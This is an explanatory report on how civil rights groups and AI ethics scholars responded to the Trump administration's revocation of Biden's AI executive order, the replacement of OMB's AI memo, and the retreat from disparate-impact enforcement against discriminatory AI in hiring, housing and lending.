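# How civil rights groups and AI ethics scholars responded to Trump's break with Biden's AI policy

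## What was the AI Bill of Rights, and how did its lead author respond to the repeal of Biden's AI policy?

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a white paper that President Joe Biden's White House published in October 2022. It sets out five protections that people should have when a computer system helps decide something important about them, such as whether they get a loan, a job or medical care. The paper had no legal force. A year later Biden signed an executive order on AI that drew on it, and in March 2024 the White House budget office turned parts of it into binding rules for federal agencies. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration has since replaced the agency rules, withdrawn guidance on AI and discrimination, and restricted which AI models the government may buy. Civil rights groups and scholars of AI ethics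 have opposed much but not all of this.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint) covers any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. How sophisticated the system is makes no difference, since a crude scoring formula can cost someone a benefit as surely as a neural network can. The five principles are:

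- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and be willing to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: systems should not cause unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, religion, age, disability or any other legally protected trait.
- Data privacy: systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how others use it.
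- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a mistake.

In the post that launched the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) mention a student whom AI video surveillance wrongly accused of cheating. Under the Blueprint, the software's maker would have tested it in realistic exam conditions before selling it, and checked whether it flagged some groups, such as disabled students, more often than others. The software would have recorded no more of the student's room than the exam required. The school would have told the student that software was watching and explained what had triggered it, and a member of staff would have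 heard the appeal quickly. The Blueprint also advises against continuous surveillance in education wherever the monitoring is likely to limit students' rights or opportunities, so the school might not have used the software at all.

But the school could also have ignored the Blueprint entirely. In a legal disclaimer in *About this Document*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes the Blueprint as "non-binding" and not US government policy. The disclaimer also gives considerable leeway to the police, who might withhold notice to protect their sources and methods, and to national security agencies, which would follow separate safeguards.

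Most of the groups that later fought Trump's AI policies had welcomed the Blueprint, with reservations on these points. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collected their reactions at the time. ReNika Moore, racial justice director at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and lobbies for constitutional rights, called the principles an important step but wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of national civil rights organizations, commended the administration. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties in digital policy, welcomed the paper. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research and advocacy group, called the Blueprint significant and added that the government had to make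 its own systems meet the same goals. Another of Trump's prominent critics is the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI and the concentration of power in the tech industry.

### From white paper to agency rules

Biden next took up roughly the condition EPIC had set. On October 30, 2023, he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Biden's AI order from here on). Section 10.1 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, to write "required minimum risk-management practices" for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", consulting the public, checking data quality, assessing and reducing discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. Biden's staff had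 derived these practices from the Blueprint and from a voluntary framework by the government's standards institute. The requirements did not apply to national security systems.

OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10 (the Biden memo), on March 28, 2024. The Blueprint influenced even its wording. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two texts and found whole sentences in common, including the instruction that testing should follow "domain-specific best practices, when available". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memo. The memo mostly dropped the Blueprint's data privacy principle, partly because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already served that purpose.

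The biggest change was the consequence of ignoring the text. An agency that had not adopted the minimum practices by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the AI in question, unless it had obtained a waiver or an extension. The rules applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which scores patients' health risks with a fairly simple statistical model, but not to a local school with cheating-detection software, because OMB has authority only over federal agencies.

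Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, led the drafting, review and adoption of the Blueprint while she was a senior official, and for a time acting director, at the White House science office. By March 2024 she was a fellow at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a left-leaning think tank, which published *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. In it, she said the administration had turned the "blueprint into a foundation". She ranked the country's AI rules and guidelines among the most thoughtful and comprehensive anywhere, and predicted that protecting fundamental rights would "spur innovation" rather than hinder it. Her praise was generous, because the OMB memo covered only federal agencies and their contractors, and a later president could have it rewritten without Congress.

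### The repeal and Nelson's reaction

Trump's main moves on AI and civil rights, in order:

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
- January 23, 2025: Trump orders a review of what agencies did under it, and a revision of the Biden memo.
- During 2025: agencies withdraw guidance on AI and discrimination, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law.
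- April 3, 2025: OMB replaces the Biden memo with M-25-21 (the Trump memo).
- April 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14281 (the disparate-impact order), against liability for neutral-looking rules that unjustifiably harm a protected group.
- July 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14319 (the "woke AI" order), on which language models agencies may buy, and publishes the AI Action Plan, his AI strategy, the same day.
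- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order that seeks to block state AI laws (the state-law order).
- June 2026: Trump asks AI companies to submit new models for government review.

The first of these came in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), in which Trump revoked 78 of Biden's actions, with the AI order fifty-ninth on the list. The stated purpose of Trump's order concerns diversity programs, the border and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI.

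Trump did not repeal the AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint is not among the 78 actions he revoked, and as a nonbinding white paper it had no legal effect to cancel. Its text is still on the archived Biden White House website. Trump did revoke the order that had told OMB to make parts of the Blueprint binding, but the rules OMB had written in the Biden memo stayed in force for another ten weeks. The memo also rested partly on two statutes that Trump could not repeal by himself. Congress had passed the AI in Government Act in 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act two years later.

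Nelson responded the same day in the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, accusing Trump of creating chaos for the people who build and use AI. She asked whether it was too much to expect developers to be open about safety testing, or agencies to hold to standards on cybersecurity and other risks. She called the repeal "politically-motivated" and "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires", with "no thoughtful replacement". She argued that it would leave the public unprotected from AI's harms and therefore unable to take up its benefits.

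The administration explained the revocation three days later in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It argued that Biden's AI order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead, and that AI development had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The fact sheet also mistakenly credits the revocation to the order Trump signed that day. Trump's letter to Congress in March, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), attributes it to the order of January 20.

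Nelson's charge of "no thoughtful replacement" was accurate when she made it, because Trump had put nothing in place of Biden's order, but it soon became outdated, at least for the government's own use of AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on January 23, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise the Biden memo and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. OMB took 70 days. In the new memo, it instructed agencies to keep "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy", and Friedler and Selbst concluded that the continuity with Biden's version was more striking than the changes. Friedler has a stake in that finding, since the surviving text is partly her own work, but it is an awkward conclusion for a critic of Trump to reach, and anyone can check it by comparing the two memos.

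Nelson's criticism about AI developers was better supported. Biden's order had also asked companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to report on safety, and the January 23 order contains no such requirement. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns to rein in large technology companies, made the same objection. In its *Statement on President Trump's Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), director Nicole Gill warned that developers would no longer have to test for or report the security threats their models pose. She also said that protections against discrimination in housing and criminal justice would disappear along with Biden's order, but this was premature because the Biden memo was still in force.

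The same distinction weakens the administration's case. Its complaint about burdens on companies fits the reporting duty but fits the practices taken from the Blueprint much less well, because those applied to agencies, and to companies only when they sold AI to the government. The administration also does not seem to have objected to agency rules as such, since it boasts in its fact sheet that Trump issued the first guidance on federal use of AI in 2020. The fact sheet gives no example of a project that Biden's order delayed and no estimate of what compliance cost.

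The January 20 order gives some support to Nelson's view of the motive. It revoked the AI policy in a batch of 78, and its explanation didn't mention AI, so the decision was hardly based on a close study of that policy. "Payback" is a stronger charge, and Nelson offers no evidence for it in her statement. Companies did stand to benefit, as the fact sheet openly states, but officials may also have sincerely believed that the rules held back American AI.

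The underlying disagreement is about whether rules slow innovation. Nelson thinks they help it, because people will not adopt a technology they have no reason to trust. In spring 2025, in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, she called governance "an essential component" of AI innovation. The White House takes the opposite view. Both sides made confident predictions, but neither her January statement nor the fact sheet contains any data on the question, which seems fairly typical of the argument in early 2025.

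### "The mirage of AI deregulation"

In January 2025 Nelson had feared that the government would do too little, but in "The mirage of AI deregulation", published in *Science* in January 2026, she argued that it was doing a great deal by other means. She explained the article a week later at an event hosted by Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. The moderator quoted her thesis that Trump had brought "not the absence of AI regulation, but instead its rearrangement", according to the event transcript, *One Year Later* (2026).

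Nelson concedes that the administration has cut formal rules and shut down or constrained the agencies that enforced them, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had looked into fraudulent claims about AI, the Federal Trade Commission, which had watched for monopoly, and the EEOC. But she argues that the government still steers AI in other ways. It has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and it uses trade policy and export controls to shape the supply of chips and minerals. It also decides which researchers get visas and which projects get grants, and it keeps trying to stop states from regulating AI. These measures aren't usually called regulation, but they affect what gets built and by whom. In her view, the administration is intervening in AI more aggressively than any administration in a generation has intervened in any policy area.

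Nelson argues that whether we call the policy deregulation matters for accountability. When an agency writes a rule, it normally publishes a notice and takes public comments, and courts can review the result. She called these mechanisms "deeply imperfect", but none of them applies when officials decide, in private and at their own discretion, to take a stake in a company. People who believe the government is deregulating will also stop watching, because they assume it is no longer involved.

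Nelson's description is persuasive, and it exposes an inconsistency. An administration that attacked Biden for "government control" of AI development later became a shareholder in a leading chipmaker. Her claim about a generation is harder to assess, because she offered no measure of aggressiveness and several of the policy tools she cited are old. Biden also restricted chip exports, and every administration decides who gets visas and research money.

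Her point about accountability also applies to Biden's AI policy more than she acknowledged at the event. OMB did put a draft of the Biden memo out for public comment, and Nelson and colleagues spent a year gathering views on the Blueprint from hundreds of people. But Biden issued his AI order at his own discretion, without a vote in Congress, which is why Trump could remove it with one line. Judged by whether a policy depends on more than the president's will, much of what Nelson praised in 2024 does only somewhat better than what she criticized in 2026.

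Later events have mostly supported her view that the government had not stepped back. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit new models for government review (NPR, *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, 2026). Less than a year and a half earlier, his White House had called Biden's demands on developers onerous and unnecessary.

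## Which safeguards survived in the 2025 OMB memo, and how did the groups judge it?

On March 6, while OMB was rewriting the Biden memo, thirteen civil rights, research and digital rights groups, including the ACLU (2025), EPIC and the Leadership Conference, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. They asked him to keep the public inventories in which agencies list how they use AI, along with related transparency rules, and the minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

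The groups tailored their case to a Republican official. They cited Trump's own executive order of December 2020, which set up the first inventories and directed agencies to protect civil rights when using AI, and they argued that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money. They also argued that federal law already required both the inventories and the minimum practices. They were right about the inventories, which the Advancing American AI Act requires each agency to keep. Their legal case for the minimum practices was weaker. They relied on the AI in Government Act, under which OMB must advise agencies on best practices for reducing "any discriminatory impact or bias", but the passage they quoted does not cover notice to individuals or a right to refuse automated treatment. OMB cut both of those provisions, among others, when it issued the Trump memo four weeks later.

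### What OMB kept and cut

The Trump administration's OMB memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), still requires every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to list its AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. The groups had asked for these inventories, but they also wanted the entries to keep explaining each system in plain language and agencies to keep telling people when AI had led to a decision against them. The memo requires neither. The groups tied notice of these decisions to due process, the constitutional rule that the government must warn people and let them object before it takes something from them.

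The minimum practices survived better. The Biden memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists fifteen, of which nine apply to all covered AI and six only to AI that affects rights. The Trump memo lists seven, but much of the drop comes from merging practices. For example, independent evaluation is now part of the impact assessment. The table draws mainly on Friedler and Selbst's comparison.

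| | Biden memo | Trump memo |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Includes even very simple models | Same |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One "high-impact" category with much the same scope |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes, in less detail |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Human review and appeals | Yes, where practicable | Yes, "when appropriate" |
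| Public inventory | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to stop using AI that fails | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Agencies test for disparities between groups and reduce harmful bias, even where it is legal | Agencies look for possible violations of civil rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations" |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Yes | No |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | Yes, where practicable | No |
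| Elections and education on the list of presumed uses | Yes | No |

Both memos list uses of AI that agencies must presume need the minimum practices, and OMB cut more from the list than elections and education. In their letter, the groups had named eight uses from the Biden list. OMB kept the entries on blocking protected speech, on police risk assessments and facial recognition, and on employment, though only federal employment. It dropped emotion detection, imitation of a person's voice or likeness, surveillance of schoolchildren, and recommendations on child custody. Screening for mortgages and apartments is only partly covered, under loans and access to public housing.

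It is hard to know how much these cuts matter. The list only creates a presumption that a use is high-impact, and the memo's definition of high-impact AI still covers any AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions about access to education, housing or credit. An agency that uses AI to decide who gets student aid should therefore reach the same conclusion as before, but it now has to apply the definition itself.

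Agencies can also avoid the practices more easily. Under the Biden memo, only an agency's chief AI officer could rule that a listed use did not need them, and only after a documented risk assessment. The Trump memo lets "an appropriate agency official" make that ruling and notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB also added an exemption for pilot programs of limited scale and duration. Notice and the opt-out survive only in these pilots, where agencies must offer participants both "when possible".

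### A benefits claim under each memo

Suppose a veteran applies for disability benefits, and the agency uses an AI tool that scores his evidence and recommends denial. Under either memo, the agency must presume that the minimum practices apply to the tool. These require the agency to test the tool beforehand, assess its likely effects, have someone outside the project review that assessment, train the staff who use the tool and monitor the results.

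Under the Biden memo, the agency would also have checked whether the tool was less accurate for some demographic groups, and whether it used something like a ZIP code as a stand-in for race. It would have consulted veterans about the design. It would have told the claimant that AI was in use and, where practicable, let him choose a human instead. If the tool led to a denial, the agency would have had to tell him so and explain how to reach someone and appeal.

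Under the Trump memo, the veteran should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but the memo doesn't require anyone to tell him about the tool. Other laws may require the agency to explain the denial, but he could easily go through an appeal without learning that software had recommended it, and never ask whether the software misread his file. This is probably the most serious loss in the memo, because an appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what went wrong.

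Biden's protections had gaps too. A claimant could not opt out of a tool that the agency used solely to detect fraud, and a chief AI officer could waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship. Probably few claimants ever benefited, because the practices had been in force for only four months when OMB replaced them. Friedler and Selbst report that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 uses that affected rights or safety, so a veteran in this position mostly lost protections that the government had promised but not yet delivered.

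### OMB's reasons

OMB does not explain in the memo why it removed the notice and opt-out requirements. Its general reasons are that agencies should drop "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and that safeguards should match the risk. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, largely blamed needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for the government's slow adoption of AI.

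This complaint has some merit. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found 94 government-wide AI-related requirements as of July 2025, after OMB had trimmed its memo. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, found that agencies and vendors could struggle to work out when in a purchase they were supposed to assess risks.

But a general case for fewer rules doesn't explain why OMB dropped the notice requirement. An agency that denies a claim normally writes to the claimant anyway, and adding a sentence about AI would hardly slow it down. OMB could have made a decent argument against the opt-out on grounds of cost, though, because agencies have to keep enough staff to do the same work by hand.

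### Continuity, and a weaker rule on discrimination

Friedler and Selbst expected an overhaul given the politics, so they call the continuity "most striking". Their main explanation is that any administration needs a document that turns broad principles into instructions every agency can follow. Federal agencies use AI for everything from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and OMB cannot write separate rules for each use. Trump's 2020 order and two statutes also pushed OMB toward a similar document. Some of the people were the same as well. Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official when the memo came out, had worked on AI policy under Biden and in Trump's first term.

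But Friedler and Selbst see a real retreat on discrimination. The words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared from the memo. Biden's version told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias" or less equity, whereas the new one covers only discrimination that is already illegal. They also worry that the instruction on "appropriate mitigations" is so vague that officials could do very little and say they had complied. The narrowing matters more because Trump, in his disparate-impact order later in April, also took a narrower view of what counts as illegal.

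Friedler and Selbst often cannot tell whether OMB removed a passage to change the policy or to shorten the memo, which it cut from about 14,700 words to 9,700. The Biden memo had two instructions on monitoring, one general and one about discrimination. Once OMB had merged the two categories of AI, an editor might have thought the more specific instruction redundant. They are also unsure about the change to impact assessments. Biden's OMB wanted agencies to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, while Trump's OMB asks more briefly for a comparison with existing processes.

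They conclude that OMB probably weakened the text on discrimination deliberately. OMB's paraphrase of the law supports them, because saving space would not explain the change in wording. In the AI in Government Act, Congress asked for best practices against "any discriminatory impact or bias". In the Trump memo, OMB cites the same act but writes of mitigating "any unlawful discrimination".

### The verdicts

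The ACLU came closest to approval. In a statement on the day of the release, it welcomed the fact that the memo kept testing, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals and human oversight. It objected that OMB had cut protections for transparency and civil rights enforcement, though the only one it named was notice. The response was warm for a group that often sues the Trump administration, but OMB had just granted much of what the ACLU had asked for in March.

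The Leadership Conference, which had signed the same letter, judged the result more harshly. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen concedes that the guidance is "strong in some areas" but argues that OMB left out critical language on civil rights enforcement and transparency. She is right about transparency, and about enforcement if she means the tests for disparities. Her complaint about a "lack of explicit civil rights guidance" is overstated, since agencies must still document a system's potential effects on civil rights, and larger agencies must include civil rights officials on their AI boards.

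Much of Wildgen's article is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which was reportedly using AI to decide which services and staff to cut. This argument is about who would apply the rules, and it may be her best one, because even a well-written memo does little if the officials in charge ignore it.

CDT also focused on implementation, but was less concerned about the memo's text. Its senior policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries called the memo a "refinement and iteration of what was already in place" in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. Anex-Ries thought agencies should build on their existing work, and CDT would judge the outcome by whether they did. Other advocacy organizations were also waiting to see how agencies would respond, some of them skeptically, according to Washington Technology's *Industry awaits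 how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025).

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was much more critical, arguing in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (2025) that the new policy "all but erases" Biden's. She differs from the other critics partly because she mainly compares two other documents, the OMB memos on how agencies buy AI. She writes that the testing requirements for AI that affects rights or safety are gone, but the new purchasing memo, as Friedler and Selbst quote it, requires contracts to comply with the minimum practices in the Trump memo, so the requirements still apply.

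Goodman's argument about the market is stronger. Biden's officials wanted to use government spending to make vendors assess and test their products, hoping that private customers would benefit too. She thinks Trump's OMB has largely given this up, along with the requirement to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, but she credits it with pushing harder against contracts that lock the government into one vendor. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also compared the purchasing memos but reached a different overall verdict, describing their continuity as "more striking than the change".

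### Did agencies comply?

The Trump memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place, sixteen months after Biden's deadline. The first inventories of Trump's second term were late. FedScoop reported that OMB had internally set deadlines of November 4, 2025 for submission and December 2 for publication, but the first date fell during a government shutdown, and agencies started publishing in January. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also reduced the paperwork by letting agencies certify their use of certain off-the-shelf products on a form instead of describing each one, though they still had to report every high-impact use individually.

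The inventories list 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. But Friedler and Selbst put the 2024 figure at more than 2,000, which would make the increase about 80% at most. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) found that 215 of these were at the VA.

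*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists another 110 systems that were presumed high-impact but that agencies ruled were not, about one for every four high-impact uses. Many of these rulings may be correct, since a tool that merely sorts documents is not the principal basis for a decision. But OMB made such rulings easier, so outsiders have good reason to check them. FedScoop also found that agencies varied a lot in how they disclosed high-impact uses, and that most of the AI in the inventories was still in pilots or earlier stages, so some of it may fall under the exemption for pilots.

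FedScoop got patchy answers when it asked agencies about compliance around the April deadline. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had not had to shut down any AI for breaking the rules. But it does not sort its inventory by risk, so the public can't tell which of its systems had to follow them. The Environmental Protection Agency was still confirming the status of its systems. Another agency had two high-impact uses that met some of the requirements, but its inventory had no information about an appeal process for either. A missing appeal process is especially worrying because, without notice or an opt-out, appeals are the main protection an individual has left.

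Later that month the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) published its own review of the memo's first year. It found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", and blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure on agencies. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, GAO found that OMB's guidance does not adequately address eight of ten privacy challenges. Biden's OMB had mostly left privacy out of its memo too, so Trump's officials inherited at least part of this problem.

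It isn't clear that compliance is worse than it was under Biden. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. Friedler and Selbst describe an especially poor performance by the Justice Department in 2024, when it listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess. Those systems included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known for false alarms, and biometric systems, which have a record of bias.

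The VA, working under the same memo, took the exercise more seriously. Its assessment of a model that flags veterans at risk of suicide admitted that the model's performance was getting worse and that clinicians might rely on the score too much. Friedler and Selbst conclude that such rules work only to the extent that each administration is willing to enforce them, and that outside groups have to keep up the pressure.

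## Why do the groups oppose the withdrawal of federal guidance on AI discrimination?

The OMB memos cover only the government's own AI. When a private employer, landlord or lender uses AI to turn someone down, that person's main federal protection is civil rights law, most of it decades old. Under Biden, several agencies published guidance on how this law applies to AI. The Trump administration has taken down some of that guidance and, more importantly, has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind much of it. The groups object mainly because they think disparate impact is the best way to challenge unintentional discrimination by AI systems.

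### What the agencies withdrew

The EEOC had published two guides to hiring software, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). One explained how such software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The other, from May 2023, dealt with disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination.

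In *When Machines Discriminate*, a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference, Chiraag Bains writes that agencies removed the Title VII guide from the web early in Trump's second term. The housing department's April 2024 guidance on screening tenants disappeared too. Bains is a civil rights lawyer who worked on racial justice in Biden's White House.

It is less clear what happened to the other documents. Bains gives these two removals as examples and does not mention the EEOC's disability guide, anything from the Labor Department, or two circulars in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithm is complex. The joint statement, in which agencies said that existing law applies to automated systems, is still on the Justice Department's website with no withdrawal notice.

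The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so its hiring guide was never binding. Removing the guide did not change the law, but it deprived employers of an explanation of how to comply and applicants of a public sign of what the agency would investigate. The administration has since targeted binding rules as well.

| What agencies targeted | What they did | What the law still says |
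|---|---|---|
| EEOC guide to hiring software | Removed it from the web, early 2025 | Title VII covers disparate impact |
| Housing department guidance on tenant screening | Removed it from the web, early 2025 | The Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact |
| Justice Department rules for recipients of federal funds | Repealed the disparate-impact provisions, December 2025 | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans intentional discrimination |
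| CFPB lending rules | Proposed dropping disparate impact, November 2025 | The administration now disputes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it |
| Hiring guidelines from 1978 | Sent the EEOC's planned repeal to the White House, October 2026 | Title VII covers disparate impact |

The Justice Department's December 2025 repeal of the rules on federal funding, made without public comment, probably did the most legal damage. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce those rules, so private plaintiffs could not take over enforcement. By contrast, workers can still sue under Title VII whatever the EEOC does with its guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC plans to repeal those guidelines, and the National Law Review notes that this would not affect how other agencies use them.

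### How disparate impact works

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a unanimous 1971 Supreme Court decision. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. These requirements had nothing to do with performance at the plant. They excluded Black applicants much more often than white ones because of the state's history of discrimination in education. The company had introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled that Duke Power had broken the law anyway, because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

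Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

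If an employer's AI résumé screener passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's (0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67). Under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule of thumb from the 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact. The screener would have had to pass at least 48 women to reach that ratio.

That ratio alone does not prove a violation. If there were only 10 men and 10 women, and 6 men and 4 women passed, the ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be luck. With 100 of each and the same pass rates, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard. Even then, the fair comparison is between qualified applicants, and perhaps fewer of the women had a license the job requires.

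Suppose the screener marks people down for gaps in their work history, and more of the women than the men have taken time off to raise children. If gaps don't predict how well people do this job, the employer should lose at the second step. If they do, the employer may pass that step, but the women could still win by showing that a screener ignoring gaps would pick equally good staff.

### Why the groups think AI makes it more important

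The usual alternative to a disparate-impact claim is a disparate-treatment claim, which generally requires proof of intent. Bains argues that this requirement suits AI poorly because developers rarely set out to discriminate. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from its mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to penalize women's résumés. A lending model can use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race even if no one designed it to. Vendors often keep their models secret, and some don't fully understand them, so a rejected applicant has little hope of proving intent.

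His best example is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived within an hour. In July 2024 a judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead. The judge did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, but without the disparate-impact doctrine Mobley might not have been able to pursue that question in court.

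Bains also thinks the search for less discriminatory alternatives suits software well. Developers can usually build several models that predict an outcome equally well, so there is often a less discriminatory one, but they may not look for it unless they could be sued. An independent monitor of Upstart, an online lender, found that its AI used no proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. The monitor identified changes to the model that would shrink the gap. Upstart accepted advice on how to test for disparities but refused to change the model because the changes would make it less accurate. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was "so small as to not be meaningful".

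Hinger, Mimbela and Morris (2025) of the ACLU are more concerned about the data companies hold. A company may know where people shop, whether they have just married, or whether they are interested in products for Black hair. This data makes it easier to sort people into groups, which can affect the job openings they see, what they pay for health insurance and whether anyone markets risky loans to them.

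Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, appeals more to employers' own interests. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, and that employers should want to know that anyway. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, even though many had already done the work successfully. She concedes that the legal doctrine is "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI.

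Her examples are the easy cases, where dropping a useless test makes hiring both fairer and more accurate. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), three law professors and a political scientist who support the doctrine, warn in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that AI may often be different. If groups really do differ in what a model predicts, perhaps because of unequal wealth or schooling, even a very accurate model will produce disparities. A lender could then defend its model as accurate. A model that satisfies one measure of fairness also typically fails another, and the doctrine gives judges little help in choosing between them. Neither Bains nor Burrows really deals with this problem. It may be smaller than it sounds, since Banks and colleagues also cite research that found the trade-off between fairness and accuracy negligible in practice.

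### The government's case

In the disparate-impact order, Trump argues that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In his view, employers have to engage in "racial balancing" to protect themselves, which is unfair to individuals and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He told agencies to make enforcement a lower priority and reconsider existing cases and settlements. In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would stop investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Hinger and colleagues.

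The administration made a more careful argument in June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked this Justice Department office, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether her agency's approach was constitutional. The office concluded that the approach was unconstitutional.

The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects one protected group more than another, so almost any employer could face a claim. In its view, an employer's safest response is to watch the racial results and adjust them, but that is itself discrimination, and the government may not pressure companies to do what it could not do directly. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out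 the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done best and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

The office also objects to the cost of complying with the 1978 guidelines. An employer whose test has an adverse impact must validate it, which by the office's count takes between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The office thinks this burden also tempts employers to avoid trouble by hiring according to race.

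The office would keep disparate impact, but only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, and with three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are relevant to the job.
- The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
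- The alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

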